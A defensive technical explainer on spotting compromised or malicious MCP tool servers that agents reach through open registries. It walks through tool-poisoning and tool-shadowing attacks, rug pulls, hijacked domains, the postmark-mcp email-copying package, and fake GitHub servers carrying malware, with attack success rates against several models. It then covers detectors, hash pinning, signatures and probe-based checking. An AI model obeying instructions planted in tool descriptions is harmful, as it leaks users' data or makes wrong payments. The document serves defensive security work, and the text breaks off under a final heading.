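# Detecting and avoiding compromised tool servers in multi-agent AI systems without central authority

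## How agents reach tools, and what can go wrong when nobody vets the servers

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop that separates an agent from a single prompt to a model. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Because the model only produces text, ordinary software turns that text into actions and the outcomes back into text for the model.

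A tool server is a program, usually run by an outside party, that offers functions an agent can call, such as searching a database or converting euros to dollars. Agents mostly connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in its release post for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

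An agent can find a tool server through a registry, which is a public list of these servers. Its requests often pass through an intermediary, which may be a router, a gateway, or another agent that relays them. The tool server and all the intermediaries that handle a request make up its route. The agent can't directly observe the machines on the route; it only sends a request and gets text back. Where no trusted body vets the servers, the agents and the people who run them have to notice if a server on the route begins to return wrong answers or copy what it receives.

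### One request, step by step

Take a company whose agents pay foreign suppliers. One agent holds an invoice for 10,000 euros, pays from a dollar account, and needs the day's exchange rate. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange runs like this:

1. The agent's software, the client, sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects. A conversion server might offer `convert_currency`, with fields for an amount and two currencies.
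2. The client puts these entries into the model's context, meaning the text from which the model works. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments: 10,000, EUR, USD.
4. The server returns a result, say a rate of 1.10 and a total of 11,000 dollars, together with a field called `isError` whose value is false. The client adds the result to the model's context, and the model goes on to the payment.

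Steps 2 and 4 both give the model text written by a stranger, and a language model has no firm boundary between information and instructions. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) explains tool poisoning, in which a malicious operator hides instructions in tool names, descriptions or schemas. The model processes these instructions as legitimate context when the client lists the tools, so harm can begin before the model calls any tool.

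The specification partly addresses this. It requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it does not explain how a client would know that a server deserves trust. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, which is sensible for one person with one assistant but much harder to keep up when a team of agents makes hundreds of calls a day.

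A tool can change after somebody approves it. If it was harmless when first approved and later becomes harmful, the change is called a rug pull. Servers may change their tool lists over time, and those that support change notifications should notify subscribed clients when they do. But these notifications cover only changes to the list, so they don't apply when an operator rewrites a tool's code and leaves its name, description and schema the same.

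Intermediaries create risks too. Since July 2026, each request sent over the web carries its method and tool name in headers, so that a gateway can route it without reading the body. Servers can also have chosen arguments copied into headers, but the specification warns developers against doing this with passwords or keys, because intermediaries can see them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), shared intermediaries may also store a tool list and hand it out again if the server has marked it as public. A router that forwards whole messages can read the arguments and rewrite the result. The four steps above give the agent no way to tell whether a rate came from the server or was substituted by a router.

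### What "without central authority" means

Here, a central authority is a body that agents rely on to decide which servers are fit to use. A system may lack one partly or completely.

The more curated lists of servers include Anthropic's directory of "connectors", its name for MCP servers that work with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, the label "Verified" means that the company has reviewed a connector for quality and security, "Community" means that it passed only automated checks, and "Custom" means that the user added it without any review. Anthropic's policy provides for reviews both at entry and afterwards. But Anthropic says that "Verification isn't a security audit" and warns users that a connector's developer runs it on machines outside Anthropic's control and can change its tools at any time.

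The official MCP Registry is open and does little to vet servers. It holds metadata about each server, including its name, where to find it and how to run it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes one real check, which requires a publisher who wants a name beginning with `com.example` to prove control of the domain example.com. This ties a server to an owner but doesn't show whether the owner is honest or competent. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work at all, but they leave up buggy servers and servers with security vulnerabilities.

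The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to package registries such as npm, which host the software, and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. The entry for a remote server may be only a web address, with no package to scan. In that case, the marketplaces are the only remaining check.

At the far end of the range, agents find servers without any list. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) mentions a proposed "server card", a file at a standard web address that describes the server to any client. An agent may also hear of a server from another agent. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of this sort, in which no agent can see the whole network and each can communicate only with its direct neighbours. Reid and colleagues call such settings open environments, to distinguish them from systems that one organisation governs alone or that several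 govern under agreed rules.

"Without central authority" covers the open registry as well as direct discovery. In both, an agent may learn that a server exists and perhaps who owns its name, but it must find out the rest itself.

### How little the registries check

OX Security took 15,465 publicly indexed servers from five registries, reduced them to 5,095 distinct hostnames, and found that no marketplace reviewed the servers. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on the study in late September, and OX's own account, *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), appeared in The Hacker News in October. OX sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

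Its most useful finding for a defender is that some hostnames had been abandoned. About 2.3 percent of them, or roughly 117, no longer led to any machine. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for between 4 and 12 dollars a year. The buyer would take over an established server's identity and receive requests from every agent still configured to call it. The official registry's check on names would presumably not stop the buyer, because the buyer would really control the domain.

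A further 0.45 percent ran through consumer tunnelling services, which expose a program on a personal computer to the internet. OX also reports that 15.6 percent of hostnames resolved to machines outside the United States. A server's location affects whether a company may lawfully send it data, but is weak evidence of whether the server is malicious.

These figures show how servers are hosted and that nobody stepped in, not how many servers are malicious. OX Security tested vetting more directly earlier in 2026, and reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that nine of eleven registries had accepted a malicious trial entry from its researchers. The academic paper *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) also found that registries lack vetting, and described how attackers could take over honest servers,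 for example because one registry could leak server owners' access tokens.

Automated scanners disagree too much for their results to serve as verdicts. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study of 64,611 servers in which existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent as risky, a signal the study describes as unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63 percent of servers in its lowest risk band. Reading the source code is not a reliable check either, because a remote server can run entirely different code from that in its public repository, as the OX article points out. Outsiders often cannot even read the tool descriptions, because many servers require a login first, as did 63 of the 76 that Sohail reached.

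### Four conditions of a server

When something is wrong with a server, it is in one of four conditions, and they call for different responses.

The simplest failure is an **outage**, in which the server does not answer or returns an error. Outages are common. Sohail tried 179 listed servers, and only 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. (OX's 2.3 percent is much lower because a hostname can still lead to a machine with no working server.) An outage delays the agent, but the agent can detect that it has no answer.

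A **gray failure** is a lasting loss of quality in a component that still responds normally and reports no error. Chen and colleagues apply the term to agents, but it also fits tool servers. The causes they list include stale memory, problems in the systems that serve the model, failures of external tools, and a change of the underlying model. Because a healthy agent also makes mistakes, they count only a sustained fall below the component's own normal level. That level differs greatly between tools. A server that summarises documents with a language model will sometimes err even when healthy, so a few bad summaries prove little. A currency server only looks up a number, so a handful of wrong rates is already suspicious.

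In **later sabotage**, a server that was honest for a time comes under an attacker's control, or its operator turns dishonest. An attacker can take over through an expired domain or a leaked token. The agent sees a good record followed by a change, much as in a gray failure, and can't tell the two apart from a single wrong rate. Stale data corrupts whichever requests happen to use it, but an attacker can choose to give wrong answers for large payments and correct ones for small payments and requests that look like tests.

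In cases of **malice from the start**, the server has no honest period for an agent to compare its current behavior against. A server that has always added one percent to its rates is consistent, so only comparison with an outside source can expose it. A patient operator may also behave well for months to build up a record, and the server looks honest to the agent until it changes.

| Condition | Does the server answer? | What one response shows | What the record over time shows |
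|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | No, or with an error | An error or nothing | A gap with a clear beginning |
| Gray failure | Yes | A well-formed answer, sometimes wrong | More errors than in the server's own past |
| Later sabotage | Yes | A well-formed answer, wrong when the attacker chooses | A good record, then a change that the attacker can keep small |
| Malice from the start | Yes | A well-formed answer, wrong or right | No honest period for comparison |

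MCP used to have a heartbeat check, a short message that operators have long used to test whether a server answers. In the June 2025 version, either side could send a `ping` to verify that the other was still responsive (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Ping* specifies a request with no parameters and an empty result as the reply. A server with corrupted exchange rates returns the same empty result as a sound one, so the check detects outages but none of the other three conditions.

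The 2026 version drops `ping`. Hefner and Roth argued, correctly, that any normal call already proves that the server is alive, and a normal call also returns something an agent could examine. But a client that records only whether the call succeeded learns no more than it would from `ping`. It may learn even less, because a reply to `tools/list` can come from an intermediary's stored copy while the server is down.

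Format checks add little protection. A tool may declare an output schema, and clients should then validate results against it, but a schema that calls for a number will accept both 1.10 and 1.13, whichever is correct.

### Harm that the response does not show

The attacks described so far corrupt a server's answer with a wrong value or an instruction inserted into text that the model will read. An agent has a chance of catching these because it can inspect the answer. But an injected instruction may also cause damage elsewhere. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* notes that a malicious server can alter how an agent uses harmless tools installed alongside it. For example, text from one server could lead the agent to make a bad payment through another.

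A server can also do harm while returning correct answers. A currency conversion server can give the right rate every time and keep a copy of every request. Its operator also writes the tool's schema, and so decides which inputs to request. A conversion needs only three values, but if the schema also has fields for the supplier's name and bank account, a cooperative model may well fill them in. MCP also lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input before it finishes, a legitimate feature that a dishonest operator could use to try to collect credentials. The damage from stolen credentials happens later and elsewhere, and nothing in the log links it to the server that took them.

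This limits every method that works by examining responses. A server can pass checks based on known test questions, second opinions and comparisons with past answers while copying everything it receives. An agent's main protection against copying is to send less, in this case only the three values, and to use credentials that give access to nothing else. The specification's advice that clients show users a tool's inputs before the call serves the same purpose.

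### The payment team

The company with the 10,000-euro invoice can illustrate each detection method. Its agents pay suppliers in several currencies and can use three conversion servers, A, B and C. They can reach each server through either of two intermediaries, R1 and R2, which makes six routes. These routes may be less separate than they look, since 65 of the 76 servers that Sohail reached sat behind a single network provider. Nobody has vetted the servers or the intermediaries.

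Server A gave correct exchange rates for months but now returns a wrong rate on one request in twenty. If the true rate is 1.10 dollars to the euro and A returns 1.13, the team pays 11,300 dollars on a 10,000-euro invoice that should have cost 11,000. If the team sends A 400 conversions of that size in a month, about 20 go wrong, and it overpays by about 6,000 dollars.

Such a fault is easy to miss. If the errors are random, the chance that ten conversions are all correct is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so an agent that tries A ten times and finds no errors has learned little about whether A is reliable. A wrong rate is also within the range of ordinary market movement, so the agent has no reason to question it unless it has something to compare it with.

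The team can't identify the cause from the error rate either. Under the 2026 version of MCP, any request can go to any of the machines that make up a server. If A runs on twenty machines and one of them holds stale rates, the team will see about one wrong answer in twenty, and A's operator may be honest and unaware of the problem. The error rate would be the same if an attacker controlled A and corrupted five percent of answers to avoid notice, or if the team's traffic to A went through a dishonest R1 that rewrote one result in twenty. Repairing the stale machine would fix the first problem and leaving A would fix the second, but in the third case the team could switch to B and still lose money through R1. The agents have only a log in which every response arrived on time, matched its schema and reported no error.

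## Checking a server before its first use

How much a team can learn about a tool server before trusting it with real work depends on whose machine runs it. A local server is a package that the team downloads and runs on its own computer, with the user's own permissions. A remote server, like the conversion servers A, B and C, runs on its operator's machine, and the team sees only the text it sends. The team can read a local server's code, freeze it and watch it run, but with a remote server it can check little more than who the operator is and what tool definitions the server sends.

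The procedure has five steps: identifying the server's publisher, reading the tool descriptions as untrusted text, pinning the version and storing a fingerprint of the definitions, running the server in a sandbox, and granting it the least access it needs to work. For a local server, the sandbox has to be ready before the second step, because a client normally gets the descriptions by starting the program, which can be enough to infect the machine.

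### Who publishes the server

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The email service Postmark publishes its own MCP server on GitHub. Another developer copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The copy worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer, including invoices and password resets. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week. Its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is based on guesses about how many organisations used the package and how much email they sent.

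A publisher check would have stopped this attack at the first version, provided the team started from Postmark and looked for the package it points to. The npm page alone is weak evidence, because a copier can reuse the name, the text and the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* notes that the genuine project came from a Postmark employee, and the npm account belonged to someone else.

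The developer's reputation would have misled the team. Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had many legitimate projects. The package's fifteen clean versions could have misled them too. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean versions covered only two days, whereas Koi writes of a tool that can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

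Popularity is no better evidence that a server is safe. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro described an operation that spread malware through fake tool servers on GitHub. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories looked like a farm of accounts created in batches. A bot had written nearly all of the 26,511 code changes. A repository from the operation came first in 18 of 54 searches a developer might plausibly run, so an agent that always took the top result would have picked malware in a third of them.

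Agents don't always search for a server before installing one. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data, and that these servers have serious flaws nobody is fixing. The check should therefore establish who the publisher is and that they still maintain the server.

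This step catches impersonation, but a genuine publisher who turns dishonest will still pass it, and so will someone who buys an expired domain.

### Tool descriptions as untrusted text

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) coined the term "tool poisoning". *MCP Tool Poisoning Attacks* (pratikdhanave, 2025) explains that the user often doesn't see the text the model reads. ClawSafety (2026) gives the example of a translation tool whose description tells the model to add a hidden recipient whenever it sends email through a different, trusted server. The translation tool never has to run for this to work. Willison (2025) discusses this kind of interference as "tool shadowing". A team therefore has to read the description of every tool a server offers, including those it never plans to call.

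Before using a server, the team should save its full reply to `tools/list`, including the notes on each input in the schema, rather than rely on what the client displays. A second model can then separate the text describing what each tool does from any text that gives the reader instructions. A currency tool's description, for example, should not need to mention other tools, local files or secrecy. The second model may itself follow a planted instruction, so it should have no tools and no access to anything secret.

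*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much of the danger lies in the text. The researchers built 114 malicious servers by combining 19 attack paths with six goals, such as stealing data or planting a backdoor. They ran the servers in two host programs (the applications in which an agent works), Cursor and Claude Desktop. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, Gemini 3.0, DeepSeek 3.1 and GPT-5. Each server got five trials in every combination of host and model that supported it.

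Attacks that relied only on a description to make the model misuse the host program's own tools succeeded in 40 to 67 percent of trials in Cursor and never in Claude Desktop. The success rate rose to 67 to 100 percent across both programs when the description only had to make the model pass an odd value to a tool, whose code carried out the rest of the attack. Malicious code that needed no help from the model succeeded every time. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist planted instructions better, but that won't help against code that runs regardless of the model's output.

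Scanners that focus on tool descriptions miss most malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested Invariant Labs' scanner, MCP-Scan, on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. The scanner caught four, all with poisoned descriptions.

### Fixed versions and stored hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing a single character of the text gives a different hash. At approval, the client puts each tool's name, description and schema into a fixed order, computes the hash and stores it. It then recomputes the hash whenever the server sends its tool list. If the hashes differ, the client blocks the tool until somebody reviews the new definition.

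Comparing hashes of a tool's description between loads stops the simplest kind of rug pull, which Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. ClawSafety reports that the tool offered a random fact of the day when the client first loaded it. On the second load, its description contained instructions for the model to forward WhatsApp messages to an attacker's number. A scan at installation would find nothing wrong, but the changed hash would expose the new description on the second load.

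The stored hash covers only the definitions. Koi says the added line was the only change in the postmark-mcp case, so the hash would presumably have stayed the same. Fixing ("pinning") the package version protects against such a change. A team that had pinned 1.0.15 would not have received 1.0.16, although a team that adopted the package two days late would have pinned the malicious version. Bishop Fox, a security firm, advises organisations to review a package before adopting it and again before changing the pinned version.

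A pin may also cover less than the team believes. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports on tests by James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight. One server, pinned to an exact release, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages a program needs) over five weeks, although nobody changed its configuration. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library and the MCP software kit.

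The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a Python package and starts it. The server's project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but the launcher ignored it. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever suitable versions the public registry offered. For one server, Corelight found 19 builds of the same release in storage, or about one every two days. Each rebuild could install a hijacked package, even one that stays online for only a few hours.

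Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch or whenever someone installed or rebuilt the server. Attackers have already compromised dependencies of this kind. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes malicious versions of 18 widely used JavaScript packages and says that the official MCP kit for JavaScript and related languages depends on the compromised packages.

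Freezing the whole set of packages works. Corelight pinned five servers to an exact state of their code, installed them once from a lock file with hashes, started them directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the list of installed packages never changed.

Frozen code misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A team that can't do this has to either keep old flaws or run new code it hasn't reviewed. Updating on a fixed schedule and testing the server in the sandbox again each time seems a reasonable compromise.

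None of these checks prevents a remote server from changing later. If its implementation changes but its tool definitions stay the same, the change shows only in its answers, which an agent can compare with recorded reference responses.

### A trial in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a disposable virtual machine, in which a program can reach only the files and network addresses the team allows. *MCP04:2025* (2025), guidance from the software security foundation OWASP, recommends such limits. It also lists warning signs, including connections to unknown domains and the silent installation of new dependencies.

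The trial has to come before ordinary use because a malicious server can act before an agent calls any of its tools. Apiiro found fake servers, two of which posed as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster and offered to check a trader's points. A user had to copy one from GitHub and point an agent at it. In Apiiro's isolated test on Windows, a hidden task began when the server started and fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds later. The malware included a data stealer and a second program that replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own. The Hacker News reports that the attackers' addresses received about $49,900, though this total may include money that was not stolen.

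Most other defences would not have stopped this attack. It involved no planted instruction, and asking the user to approve each tool call would have come too late. The server came straight from a repository, so scanners that inspect registry packages did not check it. A sandbox with no real wallet and a closed network would have contained the damage and revealed the attempted download, which ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) puts at about ten megabytes. A tool that looks up trading points does not need to fetch an encrypted program of that size. But a ten-second trial would have missed the download, and an attacker can easily set a longer delay than this one's 18 seconds.

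Postmark-mcp would have been harder to catch in a sandbox. An email tool has to contact the email service, and the hidden copies presumably went out through that same service, so a filter on network addresses would not have flagged them. The team would have had to send a test email and check the service's log for an unexpected recipient.

### Connor, an automated version of the trial

Huang and colleagues also built Connor, a detector that reads tool descriptions and tests the server in a sandbox. It looks for behaviour that departs from a tool's stated purpose, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks.

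Before the server runs, Connor's first stage breaks the start-up command into parts, matches them against 425 risky patterns, and uses a language model to check whether the command does more than install and start a server. Another model call separates the stated function in each tool's description from any injected instructions. Connor passes on only the stated function, because a poisoned description could otherwise make the attack look like the tool's purpose.

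In the second stage, Connor generates realistic user requests for each tool and gives them to an agent in a simulated host program with 13 ordinary tools, such as file access and command execution. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the agent because the attacks had succeeded against it most often. After each step, Connor finds the code that ran, extracts the parts that involve sensitive operations, and has a model summarise them. A judging model compares this evidence with the tool's stated function and all earlier steps, then allows the step, issues a warning or blocks the step. It considers earlier steps because reading a password file and sending data to a website may each look harmless alone.

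The test set contained 134 malicious servers (114 from the team and 20 from other researchers) and 130 harmless ones. Connor caught 91 percent of the malicious servers and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the harmless ones. The team then ran Connor and three rival detectors on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces. The test set counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Malicious servers caught, of 134 | False alarms, of 130 | Alerts on 1,672 public servers | Alerts that were correct |
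|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 122 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 122 | 27 | 165 | 2 |
| MCPScan (Ant Group) | 93 | 31 | 577 | 2 |
| MCP-Scan (Invariant Labs) | 78 | 51 | 212 | 0 |

Connor therefore raises fewer false alarms than AI-Infra-Guard but doesn't detect more malicious servers. This is still a large practical gain, because a person can investigate nine alerts properly and probably won't investigate 165. Seven of Connor's nine alerts were still false, because malicious servers are much rarer in marketplaces than in a test set where they make up half. Of the two malicious servers it found, one opened a remote connection that gave an attacker control of the machine, and the other searched for cryptocurrency wallets. The study gives no count of malicious servers that all four detectors missed.

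The 91 percent also combines uneven results. Connor missed nine of the 20 servers that other researchers had built, but only about three of the team's own 114. Huang and colleagues point out that eight of the nine were built for purposes outside Connor's scope. Some of these returned deliberately false information, such as invented stock prices, and Connor flagged them with a warning instead of blocking them. That may be a reasonable limit for a malware detector, but it excludes servers that return a wrong exchange rate.

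Other misses came from planted instructions that the simulated agent never acted on. Connor can also miss malicious code that doesn't run during the trial, such as code that runs only after an unusual sequence of calls to several tools. It depends heavily on reading source code, and when the researchers removed the component that summarises code, detection fell from 91 to 28 percent. Huang and colleagues designed Connor for local servers, which they describe as the majority. It would presumably be of little use against a remote server whose code the team can't obtain.

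### The least access that works

The last step is to limit what a bad server can reach, in case the earlier steps have failed. In one week, the local servers on Corelight's workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Hostile code in any of the servers' dependencies would have run with the same access.

Each server should get its own credential, limited to its task, and a closed list of the tools that the agent may call. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a list for Google's Gmail server, which lets the agent search messages and create drafts. If a planted instruction makes the model try to call a tool that deletes everything, the host program blocks the call before it reaches the network, even if the server advertises that tool. Each permission should name both the server and the tool, because a malicious server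 can offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one.

Giving a tool only the access it needs doesn't stop it from misusing that access. Postmark-mcp, for example, had to send emails to work. Nor does it stop the poisoned translation tool, which acts through an email tool that the agent is allowed to use. Separating the agents helps, because one agent can talk to the unvetted server and pass only a checked number to a second agent that makes payments. The number could still be wrong, but the server can't use it to give the second agent instructions.

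### Signed definitions and attested admission

A stored hash shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Two proposals add digital signatures. A publisher signs a text with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key's holder signed exactly that text.

In *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a publisher signs a tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions together. The client verifies the signature and compares the definition's hash with that of the version the user approved earlier. The user must approve any new version, as well as any changed content under an old version number. An impostor who copies a tool's description can't produce the genuine publisher's signature on it.

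ETDI is weaker against rug pulls than Bhatt and colleagues suggest. They propose including a hash of the tool's interface contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives, to reveal changes behind the definition. But an operator can add a hidden recipient or raise every exchange rate by one percent without changing the form of any request or reply. ETDI also requires a new version for new functionality, but it relies on the publisher to declare the change. Bhatt and colleagues published working code to show that the scheme is feasible, but no measurements of how well it stops attacks.

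Metere's attested admission applies signatures to the server as a whole. The server publishes a small signed file at a standard web address, stating its identity and how sensitive the data it may receive can be. Before any tool call, the host program checks that:

1. the file describes an MCP server and carries a signature;
2. the signer is on the host's own list, with a key that hasn't expired;
3. the list allows this signer to vouch for the stated level of sensitivity;
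4. the signature matches the text;
5. the level is high enough for the data in question, and the server's address is one the file permits, if it names any.

In strict mode, a single failed check blocks the connection. In open mode, the host program warns its operator, who decides whether to connect. Both modes record the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 disguised tool names and 14,378 forged files, and the system rejected all of them. This is roughly what one would expect, since the system accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it showed that an earlier version accepted a valid file from the wrong address, a flaw Metere then fixed. The system runs in products from Metere's own company.

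In the paper's design, admission doesn't prevent a server from misbehaving within its permitted tools or changing later, and there is no online way to cancel a stolen signing key. Public servers don't yet publish these files. For Gmail, Metere's software relies on a locally signed approval instead of one from Google.

### Who chooses the signers

Both schemes are open to the objection that they bring back the central authority open systems lack, and the objection holds for ETDI as Bhatt and colleagues describe it. A signature proves only that a certain key signed a text, so somebody has to decide which keys to trust. Bhatt and colleagues would distribute keys with the host program, through a trusted registry, or through a hierarchy of certificates. A further version of ETDI relies on an identity provider that issues tokens to tools, and they list centralised trust management among its benefits.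 They leave decentralised identities for future work.

Metere's design avoids a central authority because each host program has its own list of accepted signers. One company might accept a publisher's key and the key of an auditor it pays, while another accepts only its own key and signs a server after finishing the five steps. Metere wants MCP's maintainers to standardise the file format, but this would not let them decide which servers are fit to use.

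The reply is sound for a company with staff to do the vetting. A small team will probably keep whatever list comes with its software, which makes the list's compiler an authority in practice. An agent that has just discovered a server is even worse off, since it may recognise none of the signers.

Even that agent can benefit from signatures without trusting anyone's judgement. It can store the server's public key at first contact and accept only that key afterwards. This would stop someone who buys the server's expired domain, because they would get the address but not the private key. It wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, whose developer could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the fifteen before it. Signatures can show that an agent is still dealing with the same party, but the agent or its chosen signers must still judge whether that party is honest.

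### The payment team checks server A

Suppose the payment team applies the procedure to conversion server A. The company behind A links to the server from its website, so the publisher check succeeds. The server's only tool has a plain description and takes an amount and two currencies as input. The team stores a hash of the tool's definition and, if A signs its definitions, the public key.

Server A is remote, so the team can't freeze its code or sandbox it. The team can instead run its own client in a sandbox, send A an invented invoice, and confirm that A requests nothing beyond the three values. It then gives A no credentials and leaves payments to a separate agent.

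Server A passes all of these checks and still returns a wrong rate on one request in twenty. Its publisher is genuine, its definition hasn't changed, and its replies have the right form. The precautions keep A away from the supplier's bank details and the company's account, but they don't stop the overpayments. Finding the fault requires examining the rates themselves.

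## Probing a server with questions whose answers are known

The team can examine server A's rates by sending it a probe, a request whose correct answer the team already has, and comparing the reply with that answer. The idea predates AI agents. Sarmenta studied it at MIT as "spot-checking", a defence against sabotage in volunteer computing, where strangers lend their machines to a large calculation. De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues call tasks with known results "sentinels". They distinguish these from "twins", ordinary tasks given to several workers so that a checker can compare their answers.

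The hard part is knowing the correct answers. The team can calculate them for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. For most tools, the only practical source is the tool itself, so the team records its responses while it trusts the tool and compares later responses with that record.

Exchange rates fit neither case, because they change all day. Server A's tool takes an amount and two currencies but no date, so a response recorded today is out of date tomorrow. The team has to get the right answer from another source, such as the rate a central bank publishes each day, and allow for some movement since it was published. If the true rate is 1.10, an answer of 1.13 is off by 2.7 percent. The euro can easily move that far against the dollar in a month but rarely does in a day, so a same-day comparison would expose the error.

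### How ProbeID works

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, turned comparison with a recorded reference into a full procedure for MCP tools. They start from an agent that finds several tools with identical descriptions and must work out which of them, if any, is the one it approved earlier. ProbeID ignores the descriptions and compares behaviour:

1. While the team still trusts the tool, ProbeID generates a bank of valid requests from the tool's schema, up to 512 per tool in the main experiment with an agent. The requests include extreme values, each of the listed options, and combinations with optional fields left out. ProbeID sends them all to the tool and stores the responses.
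2. It removes whatever varies harmlessly. It deletes twelve named fields, such as timestamps and request identifiers, sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals to six places.
3. When the agent later needs the tool, ProbeID secretly draws a random subset of the bank and sends the same requests to every candidate.
4. It measures how far each candidate's responses lie from the reference, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different), and averages over the probes.
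5. It accepts the nearest candidate or abstains, meaning that it accepts none.

ProbeID needs the trusted tool only for the first step, which matters if an impostor has since replaced it.

There are two main ways to measure the difference in step 4. Structural distance counts partial differences, so a response with one wrong field out of five scores 0.2. Exact equality scores any difference as 1, which makes it more sensitive, but it can also give honest responses a score of 1 if they contain a varying field that step 2 didn't remove.

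Two thresholds determine when to abstain. The first is a maximum distance, and if even the nearest candidate exceeds it, none of the candidates behaves like the trusted tool. The second is a minimum gap between the nearest candidate and the runner-up. If the gap is smaller, the two behave so similarly that choosing between them would be a guess. When there is only one candidate, such as a server the agent already uses, only the maximum distance applies.

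The gap threshold makes sense for finding one particular tool among impostors, but the payment team can use any server that returns correct rates. If A, B and C all did, they would be equally near the reference and ProbeID would abstain. The team should instead test each server separately against the ceiling.

### How many probes are enough

The number of probes depends mostly on how different the wrong candidates are. Let the margin g be the least amount by which any wrong candidate's average distance exceeds that of the right one. With N candidates and an acceptable error probability d, picking the nearest candidate is safe if the number of probes m satisfies

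m > (2/g²) · ln(2N/d)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of random draws is far from its true value. For one candidate, the chance that the measured distance is off by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2me²). The chance that any of N candidates is off by that much is at most N times this bound. If every error is below half the margin, the right candidate is certain to be nearest. Setting e = g/2 and the bound for N candidates equal to d, then solving for m, gives the formula.

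With four candidates and an error probability of 0.05, 2N/d is 160, whose natural logarithm is about 5.08. The formula then requires 41 probes at a margin of 0.5 and 254 at a margin of 0.2. Adding four impostors, for eight candidates in total, raises the number of probes at a margin of 0.5 only from 41 to 47. But every candidate has to answer every probe, so the total number of calls rises from 164 to 376.

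These figures apply when ProbeID must choose. The version that may abstain needs about four times as many probes (163 and 1,016) to guarantee that it accepts the right tool. Its thresholds come from the same bound. The allowance for chance is e = √(ln(2N/d)/2m), the ceiling is e above the trusted tool's distance from its own record, and the minimum gap is 2e. With four candidates and 163 probes, e is about 0.125. If the trusted tool always repeats its answers exactly, the ceiling is about 0.125 and the minimum gap is about 0.25. ProbeID would then accept a candidate at 0.02 if the runner-up were at 0.55, but would abstain if the runner-up were at 0.10, because the gap would be too small. It would also abstain if the nearest candidate were at 0.40, which is above the ceiling.

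The guarantee assumes that the right tool is among the candidates and that one probe doesn't affect the response to the next. It also assumes that the margin is above zero, which nobody can confirm in advance for an impostor they haven't encountered.

### Catching server A

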